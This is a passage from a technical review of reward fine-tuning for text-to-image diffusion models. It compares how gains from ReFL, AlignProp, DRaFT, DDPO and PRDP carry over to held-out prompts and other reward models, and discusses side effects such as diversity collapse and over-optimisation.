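$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\, 0\right)$$

where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the length of the requested text and $N_e$ the smallest number of single-character edits that would correct the result. Fine-tuning SD3.5-M on this reward raised the average on the test prompts from 0.59 to 0.92.

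Zhang and Liu tested the released text model on 200 held-out prompts and counted an image as correct only if every character was right. The success rate rose from 0.19 to 0.64. Results under this stricter rule differ from the reward mostly because the reward gives partial credit. For example, a ten-letter word with one wrong letter scores 0.9 under the reward and 0 under the strict rule.

| Length of the text | Success rate before | Success rate after | Pass@32 before | Pass@32 after |
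|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 13 characters | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 14 to 16 characters | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 17 characters or more | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

The longest texts remained the hardest and had the smallest gain in success rate, although the fine-tuned model wrote them correctly five times as often as the pretrained model. They also had the largest rise in pass@32. The pretrained model failed all 32 attempts at 42 of the 200 texts, and the fine-tuned model wrote 37 of these correctly at least once. Its average success rate on the 42 was 35%, compared with 93% on the position prompts that the pretrained model had never solved.

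## Preference scores on other prompt collections and other reward models

ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore estimate which of two images a person would prefer, so an image can score higher because it matches its prompt better, looks more attractive, or both. Researchers usually fine-tune on these scores with thousands of prompts from a large collection. They can then test the model on new prompts from the same collection or on prompts from a different one. They can also score images for the same prompts with a different reward model.

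### ReFL on users' prompts

ReFL's fine-tuning prompts came from DiffusionDB, the collection of users' prompts, as did 466 of its test prompts. The other 90 test prompts came from a benchmark of difficult prompts. Xu and colleagues don't state that they kept the 466 out of the fine-tuning set, but a large overlap is unlikely. DiffusionDB has about 1.8 million prompts, so if ReFL used 20,000 of them, drawn at random, about five of the 466 would be among them. Near-duplicates are a bigger concern, because people often reword a prompt and try again.

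Even without any overlap, the 466 prompts are an easy test, because a new prompt from this collection is likely to resemble many of the old ones in subject and wording. When annotators sorted ImageReward's DiffusionDB prompts by subject, 65% fell under people or art, and a typical prompt begins "Medieval old king, rpg character, hearthstone, fantasy, elegant, highly detailed". The 90 difficult prompts are a better test of transfer.

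Raters ranked images from the pretrained model, from ReFL and from three earlier methods. The earlier methods all train on generated images with a form of the ordinary denoising loss:

- Dataset filtering scores several images per prompt and trains on the best and the worst, with the words "Weird image" added to the prompts of the worst.
- Reward weighting, a relative of RWR, rescales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies each image's loss by the result.
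- RAFT generates ten images for each of 10,000 prompts, trains on the 10,000 images with the highest rewards, and repeats the process with the updated model.

The table counts a win each time a rater ranked a model's image above another model's. The win rate counts only comparisons with the pretrained model.

| Method | Wins, users' prompts | Win rate, users' prompts | Wins, difficult prompts | Win rate, difficult prompts |
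|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1,315 | | 718 | |
| Dataset filtering | 1,394 | 55.2% | 735 | 51.7% |
| Reward weighting | 1,075 | 39.5% | 585 | 43.3% |
| RAFT, round 1 | 1,341 | 49.9% | 578 | 42.3% |
| RAFT, round 2 | 753 | 30.9% | 452 | 33.0% |
| RAFT, round 3 | 398 | 21.0% | 355 | 26.2% |
| ReFL | 1,508 | 58.8% | 808 | 58.5% |

ReFL's win rate was almost the same on the difficult prompts as on the users' prompts, while the win rate of RAFT's first round was nearly eight points lower on the difficult ones. The win totals imply about 370 decided comparisons per pair of models on the users' prompts and about 200 on the difficult ones, so the standard errors of the win rates are about 2.6 points and at least 3.5 points, respectively. ReFL's lead over the pretrained model is therefore probably real on both sets of prompts. Its lead over dataset filtering, which it beat 52% of the time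 on the users' prompts, could be due to chance.

RAFT and reward weighting both worked in their developers' experiments. Xu and colleagues suggest that those experiments used simpler prompts, which hid the methods' weaknesses. The study that introduced reward weighting, for example, used prompts that combined colours, numbers, backgrounds and objects. If this explanation is right, success on a narrow set of prompts is weak evidence that a method will work on varied ones.

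The raters followed the same ranking rules as the annotators whose choices were used to train ImageReward, so the test partly measures agreement with those rules. It also has no results for the fine-tuning prompts, so it is not possible to calculate how much of the gain on those prompts was retained on held-out prompts.

### AlignProp's split of the HPSv2 prompts

Prabhudesai and colleagues report scores on both training and held-out prompts. They took 3,200 prompts from the HPSv2 dataset, about 800 in each of four styles, and randomly split them into 600 for training and 200 for testing. These figures are apparently per style, since they mention 2,400 training prompts elsewhere. They trained each method on the HPSv2 reward for 100 epochs.

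The last column of the table shows how far the retained gain could vary just because the published scores are rounded to two decimals. Each score can be off by up to 0.005, so each gain can be off by up to 0.01.

| Model | Fine-tuning prompts | Held-out prompts | Gain, fine-tuning | Gain, held-out | Retained gain | Range from rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 2.74 | 2.86 | | | | |
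| RWR | 2.81 | 2.91 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| DDPO | 2.87 | 2.93 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.43 to 0.67 |
| AlignProp | 3.30 | 3.32 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.79 to 0.85 |

On held-out prompts, AlignProp kept about four-fifths of its gain. DDPO hardly improved on its own fine-tuning prompts and gained only 0.07 on held-out ones, so the much smaller share it kept (0.54) doesn't support conclusions about transfer.

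The pretrained model scored 0.12 higher on the held-out prompts than on the fine-tuning prompts, which is odd because a random split should give two sets of about equal difficulty. Even an uneven mix of styles would not explain the gap, since Clark and colleagues found that the average scores of the four styles differed by at most 0.07 on the same scale. The gap is about as large as DDPO's whole gain, and it makes the final scores misleading on their own. AlignProp's score rose less on the held-out prompts than on the fine-tuning prompts, yet it finished higher on the held-out prompts.

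#### The human study

Prabhudesai and colleagues also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare images from AlignProp with images from other models. All the models except the pretrained one were fine-tuned on HPSv2. The workers judged which image was more consistent with the text and, in a separate question, which had better quality. Each task received 500 responses.

| AlignProp compared with | Preferred for quality | Preferred for agreement with the text |
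|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 79.2% | 65.6% |
| ReFL | 71.2% | 65.0% |
| DDPO | 82.4% | 63.6% |

The paper doesn't specify whether the prompts in this study came from the training or the test set, so the results can't be counted as evidence of transfer to held-out prompts. They do support the claim that people like images with higher HPSv2 scores.

AlignProp beat DDPO about as often as it beat the pretrained model. With 500 responses, each percentage has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the differences between those two rows could be due to chance. The similar win rates fit the scores, which suggest that DDPO barely changed the model. The preference for AlignProp was much stronger for quality than for agreement with the text, although HPSv2 takes the prompt into account.

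### From one prompt collection to another

To test transfer between two prompt collections, Clark and colleagues trained two DRaFT-1 models with HPSv2 as the reward, one on HPDv2's training prompts and the other on Pick-a-Pic prompts, and scored both on HPDv2's test prompts. HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2, contains prompts from DiffusionDB and captions from MS-COCO. Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore, contains prompts that people typed into a web app for generating and comparing images.

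| Test prompts | Pretrained | Trained on HPDv2 prompts | Trained on Pick-a-Pic prompts | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animation | 0.2726 | 0.3494 | 0.3399 | 0.88 |
| Concept art | 0.2661 | 0.3488 | 0.3358 | 0.84 |
| Painting | 0.2666 | 0.3485 | 0.3385 | 0.88 |
| Photographs | 0.2727 | 0.3400 | 0.3188 | 0.69 |
| Average | 0.2695 | 0.3467 | 0.3332 | 0.83 |

The last column divides the gain of the Pick-a-Pic model by the gain of the HPDv2 model on the same prompts. Neither model was trained on the test prompts, so the ratio shows how much of the gain from fine-tuning remains when the training prompts come from a different collection. Like the GenEval ratios, it compares two models and so is not strictly a retained gain, but prompt difficulty is the same for both.

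The Pick-a-Pic model kept most of the gain on the three kinds of artwork but only about two-thirds on photographs. DRaFT-LV shows the same pattern, with 0.78 overall and 0.64 on photographs. This is possibly because photograph prompts are often plain captions, such as "A bunch of people on skiing on a hill", which may be rarer among the requests people type into a web app. HPSv2 may add to the difficulty, since Clark and colleagues found that it generally encourages colourful, less photorealistic images. A model that learned this style from other prompts has to adapt it for photographs.

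### What a larger prompt set buys

DRaFT's large runs used a large prompt collection, but Clark and colleagues also fine-tuned on HPSv2 with only the 45 animal prompts. They show images of other subjects from this model and conclude that the learned style carries over well, but they give no scores. Scoring the model on the HPDv2 test prompts would have shown how much of the 0.077 gain in the table above is possible with 45 prompts. A fair comparison would also need equal amounts of training, because the large runs used 20 times as many images.

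#### PRDP on 100,000 prompts

In *PRDP*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a set of 45 prompts and on a set of more than 100,000. They found that DDPO worked on the smaller set and failed on the larger one, and they developed another method for the larger set.

PRDP, short for proximal reward difference prediction, starts from the same goal as DPOK, a high reward with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. Write $\bar{x}$ for the whole denoising path that ends in the image $x_0$. The best possible model $p^*$ then satisfies

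$$\log\frac{p^*(\bar{x} \mid c)}{p_{\text{pre}}(\bar{x} \mid c)} = \frac{r(x_0, c)}{\beta} - \log Z(c)$$

where $Z(c)$ is a constant that nobody can compute. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the equation for one image is subtracted from the equation for another image with the same prompt:

$$\log\frac{p^*(\bar{x}^a \mid c)}{p_{\text{pre}}(\bar{x}^a \mid c)} - \log\frac{p^*(\bar{x}^b \mid c)}{p_{\text{pre}}(\bar{x}^b \mid c)} = \frac{r(x_0^a, c) - r(x_0^b, c)}{\beta}$$

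PRDP generates several images per prompt and trains the model to predict the difference in reward between the two images in every pair, minimizing the squared error. Like DDPO, it clips its updates and needs only the reward's value, not its gradient.

The small experiment used prompts of the form "A painting of a deer", with DDPO's 45 animals. DDPO raised the HPSv2 score from 0.2855 to 0.3398, and PRDP raised it to 0.3471. Deng and colleagues scored these models only on the 45 fine-tuning prompts.

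The large experiment trained models on HPDv2 prompts and tested them on 500 of those training prompts, 500 test prompts from Pick-a-Pic, and 800 HPDv2 test prompts in each of four styles, with 64 images per prompt. The middle columns show HPSv2 scores for models trained with HPSv2 as the reward. The last two columns show PRDP's retained gains, calculated from the published scores, for its HPSv2-trained model and for a second model trained and scored with PickScore.

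| Prompts | Pretrained | DDPO | PRDP | Retained gain, HPSv2 | Retained gain, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 training | 0.2685 | 0.2464 | 0.3175 | | |
| HPDv2 animation | 0.2737 | 0.2673 | 0.3223 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| HPDv2 concept art | 0.2656 | 0.2558 | 0.3175 | 1.06 | 1.14 |
| HPDv2 painting | 0.2654 | 0.2570 | 0.3172 | 1.06 | 1.17 |
| HPDv2 photographs | 0.2750 | 0.2093 | 0.3159 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
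| Pick-a-Pic test | 0.2665 | 0.2501 | 0.3050 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Averaged over the four HPDv2 styles, PRDP's retained gain was 0.99 for HPSv2 and 1.00 for PickScore. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because the model had trained very little on its training prompts. The run made 64,000 random draws (64 in each of 1,000 rounds) from more than 100,000 prompts, so over half of the "seen" prompts would never have come up, and most of the others would have come up once, with eight images. In the small experiment, by contrast, each animal had more than a thousand images.

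With a large prompt set, the model can learn little that is specific to any one prompt, so testing on new prompts from the same collection is almost the same as testing on the training prompts. Prompts from another collection are a more informative test. On Pick-a-Pic, PRDP kept 79% of its gain with either reward.

Part of the remaining shortfall may come from the Pick-a-Pic prompts themselves. Deng and colleagues also trained a PRDP model on Pick-a-Pic, using DRaFT's weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score as the reward. The model's reward still rose slightly less on new Pick-a-Pic prompts (0.32) than on the HPDv2 test prompts (an average of 0.34). The gain was again smallest for photograph prompts, at 0.23.

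#### Why DDPO failed on many prompts

DDPO ended up below the pretrained model on all six sets of prompts when trained on HPSv2, and on four of the six when trained on PickScore. Deng and colleagues report that it produced irrelevant, low-quality images and sometimes pure noise. The retained gain is useless when both scores fall, because dividing one loss by the other gives a positive number. On Pick-a-Pic, DDPO's HPSv2 score fell by 0.0164, compared with 0.0221 on the training prompts, which gives a respectable-looking retained gain of 0.74.

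Deng and colleagues' explanation is that DDPO can no longer normalise the reward separately for each prompt, because each prompt came up only about five times in the whole run, too few to estimate its average reward. DDPO uses the average over the whole batch instead, which favours prompts that happen to score well. To check this, they switched off per-prompt normalisation in the experiment with 45 animals, and training became unstable there too.

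DDPO raised the HPSv2 score on its own fine-tuning prompts by 0.054 with 45 prompts and by 0.013 with the 2,400 prompts in the AlignProp experiment, but lowered it by 0.022 with more than 100,000. In these experiments, DDPO was less effective at raising the reward when the prompt set was larger, although the base models and training lengths also differed.

Separate normalisation may not be essential, however. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 2 on 1.5 million DiffusionDB prompts, using a policy gradient much like DDPO's. They normalised rewards over each batch, which Deng and colleagues blame for DDPO's failure, yet the ImageReward score rose steadily. They used 2,048 images per round, four times as many as Deng and colleagues, and added the ordinary pretraining loss. Either difference could have kept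 training stable.

The GRPO methods of 2025 avoid the problem by normalising within each prompt's group of images, and PRDP's pairs do much the same job.

#### More prompts from one collection

Zhang and colleagues tested their model on 2,000 held-out DiffusionDB prompts and on PartiPrompts, a benchmark of more than 1,600 challenging prompts in many categories. Its ImageReward score rose by 0.675 on the held-out DiffusionDB prompts and by 0.317 on PartiPrompts, or 47% as much, even though the model was trained on well over a million prompts. The pretrained model already scored higher on PartiPrompts, so there may have been less room for improvement. The reward model had also been trained only on DiffusionDB prompts.

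They also tested whether a larger number of objects helps. They used 450 of 532 kinds of object to build more than a million training prompts, such as "an apple next to an avocado", and kept the other 82 for testing. The reward was an object detector's average confidence that the requested objects were present. It rose about as much on prompts with held-out objects (0.129) as on prompts with training objects (0.127).

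This is better than Flow-GRPO's overall result with 60 training classes, where about 0.81 of the gain carried over to held-out objects. But the Pinterest reward checked only whether the objects were present, not where they were. On the most similar part of the Flow-GRPO test, prompts for two objects with no set arrangement, the ratio was already 1.00 with 60 classes, so the larger list may have made no difference.

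None of these experiments varies the number of prompts alone. A proper test would fine-tune the same model with the same method and total number of images on different numbers of prompts, for example 45, 1,000 and 100,000, and score every version on the same outside benchmark. It should also vary the range of subjects separately from the number of prompts, because training on 1,000 prompts about 45 animals might transfer no better than training on 45 prompts.

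### When another model does the scoring

In the remaining DRaFT test, Clark and colleagues fine-tuned on PickScore and measured the result with HPSv2. The HPSv2 score rose from 0.2695 to 0.2875, 23% of the gain from training DRaFT-1 directly on HPSv2. They describe this as transferring "fairly well". The new score was still higher than the 0.2786 of Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, the best other pretrained model in their comparison.

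This 0.23 and the 0.83 for Pick-a-Pic prompts measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show that changing the reward is about four times as damaging as changing the prompts. A new prompt collection tests whether the generator applies what it has learned to other requests, while a new reward model tests whether the result is an improvement by another standard. For example, if HPSv2 overvalued bright colours and a generator learned to oversaturate every image, its HPSv2 score would rise on any prompt collection, but its score from a reward model without that bias might not rise at all.

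The results by style support the distinction. Changing the prompt collection reduced the gain much more for photographs than for artwork, whereas changing the reward model left 23% to 24% of DRaFT-1's gain in each of the four styles.

#### ReFL with three rewards

Xu and colleagues found much better transfer between rewards. They trained three ReFL models, one on HPS (the predecessor of HPSv2), one on PickScore and one on ImageReward, and scored all three with ImageReward. Raters also compared each model's images with the pretrained model's.

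| Reward used for training | ImageReward, users' prompts | ImageReward, difficult prompts | Human win rate, users' prompts | Human win rate, difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained) | 0.106 | 0.186 | | |
| HPS | 0.475 | 0.465 | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| PickScore | 0.462 | 0.491 | 56.9% | 55.1% |
| ImageReward | 0.607 | 0.482 | 58.4% | 58.7% |

On the users' prompts, training on HPS or PickScore produced more than 70% of the ImageReward gain from training on ImageReward itself, and on the difficult prompts it produced almost all of it. Greater similarity in how the reward models are built can't explain why, because ImageReward uses BLIP, while the two models in the DRaFT test, PickScore and HPSv2, both started from the same version of CLIP.

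A likelier reason is how far each method optimised the reward. ReFL used a small reward weight, a single pass through the data and the pretraining loss as a constraint. Choosing the best of 64 images from the pretrained model raised ImageReward to 1.34 on the users' prompts, more than twice the score of the ReFL model. DRaFT trained for 10,000 updates with no such constraint. Early, obvious improvements, such as removing deformed limbs, may raise the scores from two reward models, while later changes that exploit the peculiarities of one model may raise only that model's score. Clark and colleagues treated a falling score from a second reward model as a sign of over-optimisation, and used it to compare remedies such as LoRA scaling, early stopping and a KL penalty.

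Choosing the best of 64 images also did better than ReFL fine-tuning with human raters. On the users' prompts, raters preferred the chosen images to ordinary ones 67% to 73% of the time, depending on the reward model, compared with 53% to 58% for images from the ReFL models. Light fine-tuning therefore achieved only part of the improvement possible with these reward models.

#### Rewards that measure different things

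Agreement between two preference models is unsurprising, since both learned from people's choices. Zhang and colleagues found that gains carried over far less between ImageReward and their object detector. Training on ImageReward raised the detection score by 0.016, compared with 0.128 from training on detection. Training on detection raised the ImageReward score by 0.031, compared with 0.510 from training on ImageReward.

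A single model trained on ImageReward, object detection and a reward for varied skin tones achieved 84% of the ImageReward gain and 66% of the detection gain of models trained on each of those rewards separately.

#### Human raters

Human judgments are another way to check a reward. Zhang and colleagues reimplemented four earlier methods, trained each on the same 1.5 million prompts using ImageReward as the reward, and had people compare images for 300 DiffusionDB prompts and 100 PartiPrompts. Five raters judged each pair. The ratio in the table is the gain on PartiPrompts divided by the gain on held-out DiffusionDB prompts.

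| Method | ImageReward, DiffusionDB | ImageReward, PartiPrompts | Ratio of gains | Rank with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained (Stable Diffusion 2) | 0.170 | 0.414 | | |
| Policy gradient (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.845 | 0.731 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Reward weighting | 0.438 | 0.624 | 0.78 | 2 |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 0.632 | 0.34 | 3 |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 0.832 | 0.37 | 4 |
| RAFT | 0.338 | 0.504 | 0.54 | 5 |

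ReFL had by far the highest ImageReward score on both prompt collections but came fourth in human evaluation. Zhang and colleagues found too much detail and fine-grained noise in its images. Reward weighting came second in human evaluation, despite a much lower ImageReward score.

This nearly reverses the ranking by Xu and colleagues, whose raters preferred ReFL to reward weighting 67% of the time. Xu and colleagues trained every method for one epoch, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained each method until its reward stopped rising, except RAFT, which diverged. Longer training gave ReFL more opportunity to exploit ImageReward's errors.

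Zhang and colleagues suspect that backpropagation is more prone to this because it follows the reward model's own gradient. Their experiment can't separate that explanation from the effect of a higher reward, since ReFL reached 1.29 and their own model only 0.845. Human ratings of an earlier ReFL checkpoint that also scored about 0.845 would be a fairer test.

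## Side effects that spread to unseen prompts

Reward fine-tuning also changes images in unintended ways, such as adding the fine-grained noise seen in ReFL's images. Other side effects range from a new drawing style to producing the same picture for every prompt. The evidence from held-out prompts mostly concerns style, while researchers have documented the worst failures only on fine-tuning prompts.

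| Side effect | Method and reward | Where researchers saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Artwork instead of photographs | DDPO, aesthetic score | Fine-tuning animals, new animals and everyday objects |
| Cartoon-like images | DDPO, LLaVA reward | Fine-tuning prompts; nobody counted cartoons on held-out ones |
| More colourful, less photographic images | DRaFT, HPSv2 | Fine-tuning animals and other subjects |
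| Too much detail | DRaFT-LV, three rewards combined | Prompts for simple drawings, probably held-out |
| The same image for every prompt | AlignProp with full backpropagation | During fine-tuning |
| Very similar images | DRaFT, aesthetic score | Fine-tuning animals |
| Noise without a subject | DDPO, large files | During fine-tuning |
| Written numbers instead of the right count | DDPO, LLaVA reward | Fine-tuning prompts |
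| Falling aesthetic score | DDPO, ImageReward | One fine-tuning prompt |

### Artwork and cartoons

Fine-tuning on the aesthetic score with DDPO changed Stable Diffusion's pictures of animals from naturalistic images to artistic drawings. Black and colleagues note that the highest-rated images in the predictor's training data were mostly artwork, so the reward favoured art, though nobody had intended it to. The same change appeared in their samples of new animals and everyday objects, which were not among the 45 fine-tuning prompts. The fault in their scorer may have influenced which style emerged, but it doesn't explain why the style spread to other prompts.

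With this reward, the gain on held-out prompts and the side effect are probably much the same thing. If an image of a toaster scores higher because it now looks like a painting, the higher score adds to the gain, even though a user who wanted a photograph is worse off.

DDPO's alignment model drifted towards cartoons instead, for which Black and colleagues suggest two possible reasons:

- In the pretraining data, animals doing everyday human activities may appear more often in cartoons than in photographs.
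- LLaVA may find it easier to recognise what is happening in a simple, cartoon-like image, which would earn cartoons a higher reward.

The first explanation could work even if LLaVA treated cartoons and photographs alike. Suppose 20% of the pretrained model's images for "a bear riding a bike" are cartoons, and it gets the scene right in 30% of the cartoons but only 5% of the photographs. Out of 100 images, six cartoons and four photographs would be correct. Cartoons would make up 20% of all the images but 60% of the correct ones, so a policy gradient that reinforced correct images would also reinforce cartoons.

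Two fairly easy tests could separate these explanations. One would show LLaVA a cartoon and a photograph that both depict the same scene correctly, to see whether it favours the cartoon. The other would count the cartoons among the pretrained model's successes, to check the second explanation. Black and colleagues report neither test, and both explanations could be true.

Clark and colleagues trained their HPSv2 model on prompts about 45 animals, and its style spread to other subjects. They present this as good generalisation, but whether it is good depends on what the user wanted. They also trained separate versions for photographs and paintings because the reward models behave differently for each.

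None of these papers measures how much of the style change carries over to held-out prompts. The retained-gain formula could measure this if the share of images that a classifier labels as cartoons replaced the reward. For example, if that share rose from 10% to 80% on fine-tuning prompts and from 5% to 45% on held-out ones, the retained share would be 40 / 70, or about 0.57. Comparing that figure with the retained gain in alignment would show whether the style change carries over more than the improvement in alignment does.

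### Detail that the prompt rules out

A new default style is mainly harmful when users can't override it by asking for something else. Clark and colleagues saw this in their large DRaFT-LV model, which they trained on PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score together. It sometimes produced detailed images even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing, which they call over-generalisation.

Two of the three rewards take the prompt into account, so they could have penalised the extra detail. Perhaps requests for simple pictures were too rare in the training set to matter, or the preference models overvalue detail. Clark and colleagues show examples of the problem but don't report how often it occurs. Its frequency could be measured by generating images from prompts such as "a simple line drawing of a chair" and scoring them for both simplicity and quality.

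Fine-tuning can teach a model to disregard part of a prompt. Prabhudesai and colleagues did this deliberately, using AlignProp to fine-tune a model on prompts that asked for an object "and books" while rewarding images in which a detector found no books. The model learned to leave the books out. In a safety filter, such a change should spread to every prompt that might produce the unwanted content, but a model that also removed the books from "a public library" would have over-generalised.

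Clark and colleagues saw a milder case when they fine-tuned a model to avoid images that a classifier flags as sexual or otherwise unsafe. For the prompt "swimsuit", the original model mostly drew people wearing swimsuits, while the fine-tuned one drew swimsuits laid flat. This removes the risk of unsafe images along with harmless pictures of swimmers.

### Diversity collapse

Diversity can collapse across prompts, so that prompts for a fox and a toaster produce the same image, or within a prompt, so that every fox looks the same regardless of the starting noise. In AlignProp's early runs with full backpropagation, the model generated the same image for every prompt within two epochs. It would presumably do the same for held-out prompts, though Prabhudesai and colleagues don't report testing this.

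AlignProp reduced the problem by cutting off backpropagation at a random step, but shorter backpropagation doesn't remove it altogether. DRaFT's fine-tuning for aesthetic reward on the 45 animal prompts also eventually produced very similar, high-scoring images, even though some variants backpropagated through only one step.

#### Why the reward favours one image

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, trace diversity collapse to the objective itself. (They are a different group from the developers of Flow-GRPO.) With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, PRDP's equation for the best possible model can be rewritten for the finished image as

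$$p^*(x_0 \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{pre}}(x_0 \mid c)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x_0, c)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take two images that the pretrained model generates equally often, with rewards that differ by 0.1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model generates the better one $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as often. At $\beta = 0.01$, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the image with the highest reward, assuming there is only one. Mathematicians call such a distribution a Dirac delta.

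The formula also suggests that the kind of collapse depends on whether the reward takes the prompt into account. An image-only reward has the same best image for every prompt, as long as the pretrained model has some chance of producing it for each one. Without a penalty, the optimal model therefore ignores the prompt. A prompt-dependent reward can have a different best image for each prompt, so the optimal model would still draw a fox or a toaster when prompted for one, but only one version of each. Real training stops well short of either extreme, and the practical question is how much variety it loses.

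#### Two remedies that failed

Clark and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by adding dropout to the aesthetic predictor. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network each time it runs, so that the generator can't exploit any single weakness of the predictor. The images still collapsed, even at a dropout rate of 0.95.

If the predictor is linear, there is a simple explanation. Write its score as $\sum_i w_i z_i$, where $z_i$ are the numbers in the image's CLIP vector. Dropout at rate $p$ keeps each term with probability $1-p$ and divides the terms it keeps by $1-p$. The average score is then

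$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \frac{m_i}{1-p}\,w_i z_i\right] = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for a term that dropout keeps and 0 otherwise. The average gradient is unchanged too. Dropout makes each update noisier, but over many updates the generator still moves towards the same favourite image.

They also added a reward for differences between images in the same batch. Comparing all pairs took too much computation, so they compared each image only with its counterpart in the reversed batch. With the batch size of four in their small experiments, this covers two of the six possible pairs. They measured difference either pixel by pixel or with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. Neither was satisfactory. Giving LPIPS a large weight made the batch more varied but lowered the aesthetic score and could lead to overly stylised images.

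### High rewards for bad images

Over-optimisation can also destroy the content of an image. When Black and colleagues used DDPO to reward large image files, the model at first added sharp edges and fine texture. With further training, the reward still increased, but the subject disappeared and only high-frequency noise remained.

The counting experiment also failed. Its prompts asked for a number of animals, and the reward depended on LLaVA's description of the image. The model fine-tuned with DDPO learned to add a written label, which LLaVA used as the count. One image showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas", and LLaVA described six turtles, so the model could earn the reward without learning to spell correctly. Researchers call this use of misleading text a typographic attack.

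Black and colleagues found both failures during fine-tuning but did not test whether they spread to held-out prompts. Written labels could plausibly appear in images for held-out prompts that contain a number, such as "six teapots", but would be more surprising for prompts without one.

CLIP similarity is another reward that a model can exploit. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned on it with the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes". The similarity score kept improving, but image quality declined after many training steps.

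A second score can reveal over-optimisation before it becomes obvious. Black and colleagues reran DPOK's four prompts without a KL penalty, training on ImageReward and also tracking the aesthetic score. For "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score dropped within 25,000 scored images. They considered this over-optimisation significant but neither severe nor unreasonably fast, and the model still produced high-quality images after 20,000 scored images.

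ImageReward's agreement with human labellers was also lowest on counting, which may be why results on this prompt deteriorated first, though with only four prompts this could be a coincidence. The model also trained on an unusually large number of images per prompt. If the four prompts came up equally often, each had about 6,000 images, compared with about 1,100 for each of the 45 animals in DDPO's aesthetic run.

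### The disagreement over KL penalties

Over-optimisation means moving too far from the pretrained model, so a KL penalty is the obvious remedy. Fan and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning with DPOK on the prompt "A green colored rabbit", with and without the penalty, and scoring 50 images from each model. The model trained with the penalty had high ImageReward and aesthetic scores, while some images from the model trained without it had over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes.

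A result from another prompt, "A dog on the moon", also suggests that DPOK can raise the reward without making the image worse. When the learned baseline raised ImageReward, the aesthetic score rose slightly too, from 5.57 to 5.60.

In supervised fine-tuning, the penalty worked less well. Fan and colleagues tried two forms at four strengths each. The simpler form adds a constant $\gamma$ to every image's reward before using it as a weight. With $\gamma = 2$, images with rewards of 1 and 0 get weights of 3 and 2, so the better image counts only 1.5 times as much. Adding the constant barely improved visual quality and tended to lower ImageReward. The other form keeps the network's predictions close to the pretrained model's. It reduced over-saturation more noticeably, but at high strengths it greatly lowered the reward.

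DPOK's runs on 104 and 183 prompts also kept their aesthetic scores, but this is weak evidence that the KL penalty preserved them. Those runs used a KL weight of only 0.001, a tenth of the usual value. They also used at most about 480 training images per prompt, compared with 20,000 for the single-prompt models. The images may have stayed good simply because no prompt had enough training to degrade them.

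Black and colleagues doubted that a KL penalty was worth adding. They cited a 2022 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which suggests that the penalty may in practice be equivalent to stopping training earlier. The DPOK ablation doesn't test this, because it compares a penalised model with an unpenalised one at the end of training. An earlier checkpoint of the unpenalised model might have done just as well.

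#### Why the penalty may be too weak

Liu, Li and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is a poor defence against diversity collapse in particular. They write the gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta \cdot \left(r - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{pre}}}\right)\right]$$

The penalty is averaged only over images that the current model generates, so kinds of images that the model has stopped producing no longer contribute to it.

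Suppose the pretrained model draws foxes in ten equally common compositions, and the fine-tuned model uses only one of them. Each fox it draws is now ten times as probable as before, so the logarithm of that ratio is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ for every image. A constant has no effect on the average gradient, for the same reason that subtracting a prompt's mean reward has none, so the penalty does nothing to bring back the other nine compositions. At $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty also subtracts only 0.023 points from the reward, which a slightly higher-scoring composition could make up for.

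#### KL penalties in later experiments

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared several KL-regularised methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the aesthetic score as the reward and a limit on how many times each method could query it. PPO with KL is a policy gradient method much like DPOK. SEIKO trains its own approximation of the reward and backpropagates through it. SQDF, the paper's own method, also uses such an approximation. The table gives averages over three training runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The diversity score is based on DreamSim, another learned measure of visual similarity.

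| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL | 6.63 (0.45) | −1.35 (1.30) | 0.44 (0.15) |
| SEIKO, bootstrap version | 7.80 (0.11) | −1.69 (0.64) | 0.24 (0.13) |
| SEIKO, UCB version | 7.49 (0.18) | −1.08 (0.96) | 0.32 (0.24) |
| SQDF, bootstrap version | 7.87 (0.11) | 1.14 (0.08) | 0.53 (0.02) |
| SQDF, UCB version | 7.87 (0.15) | 1.10 (0.12) | 0.54 (0.04) |

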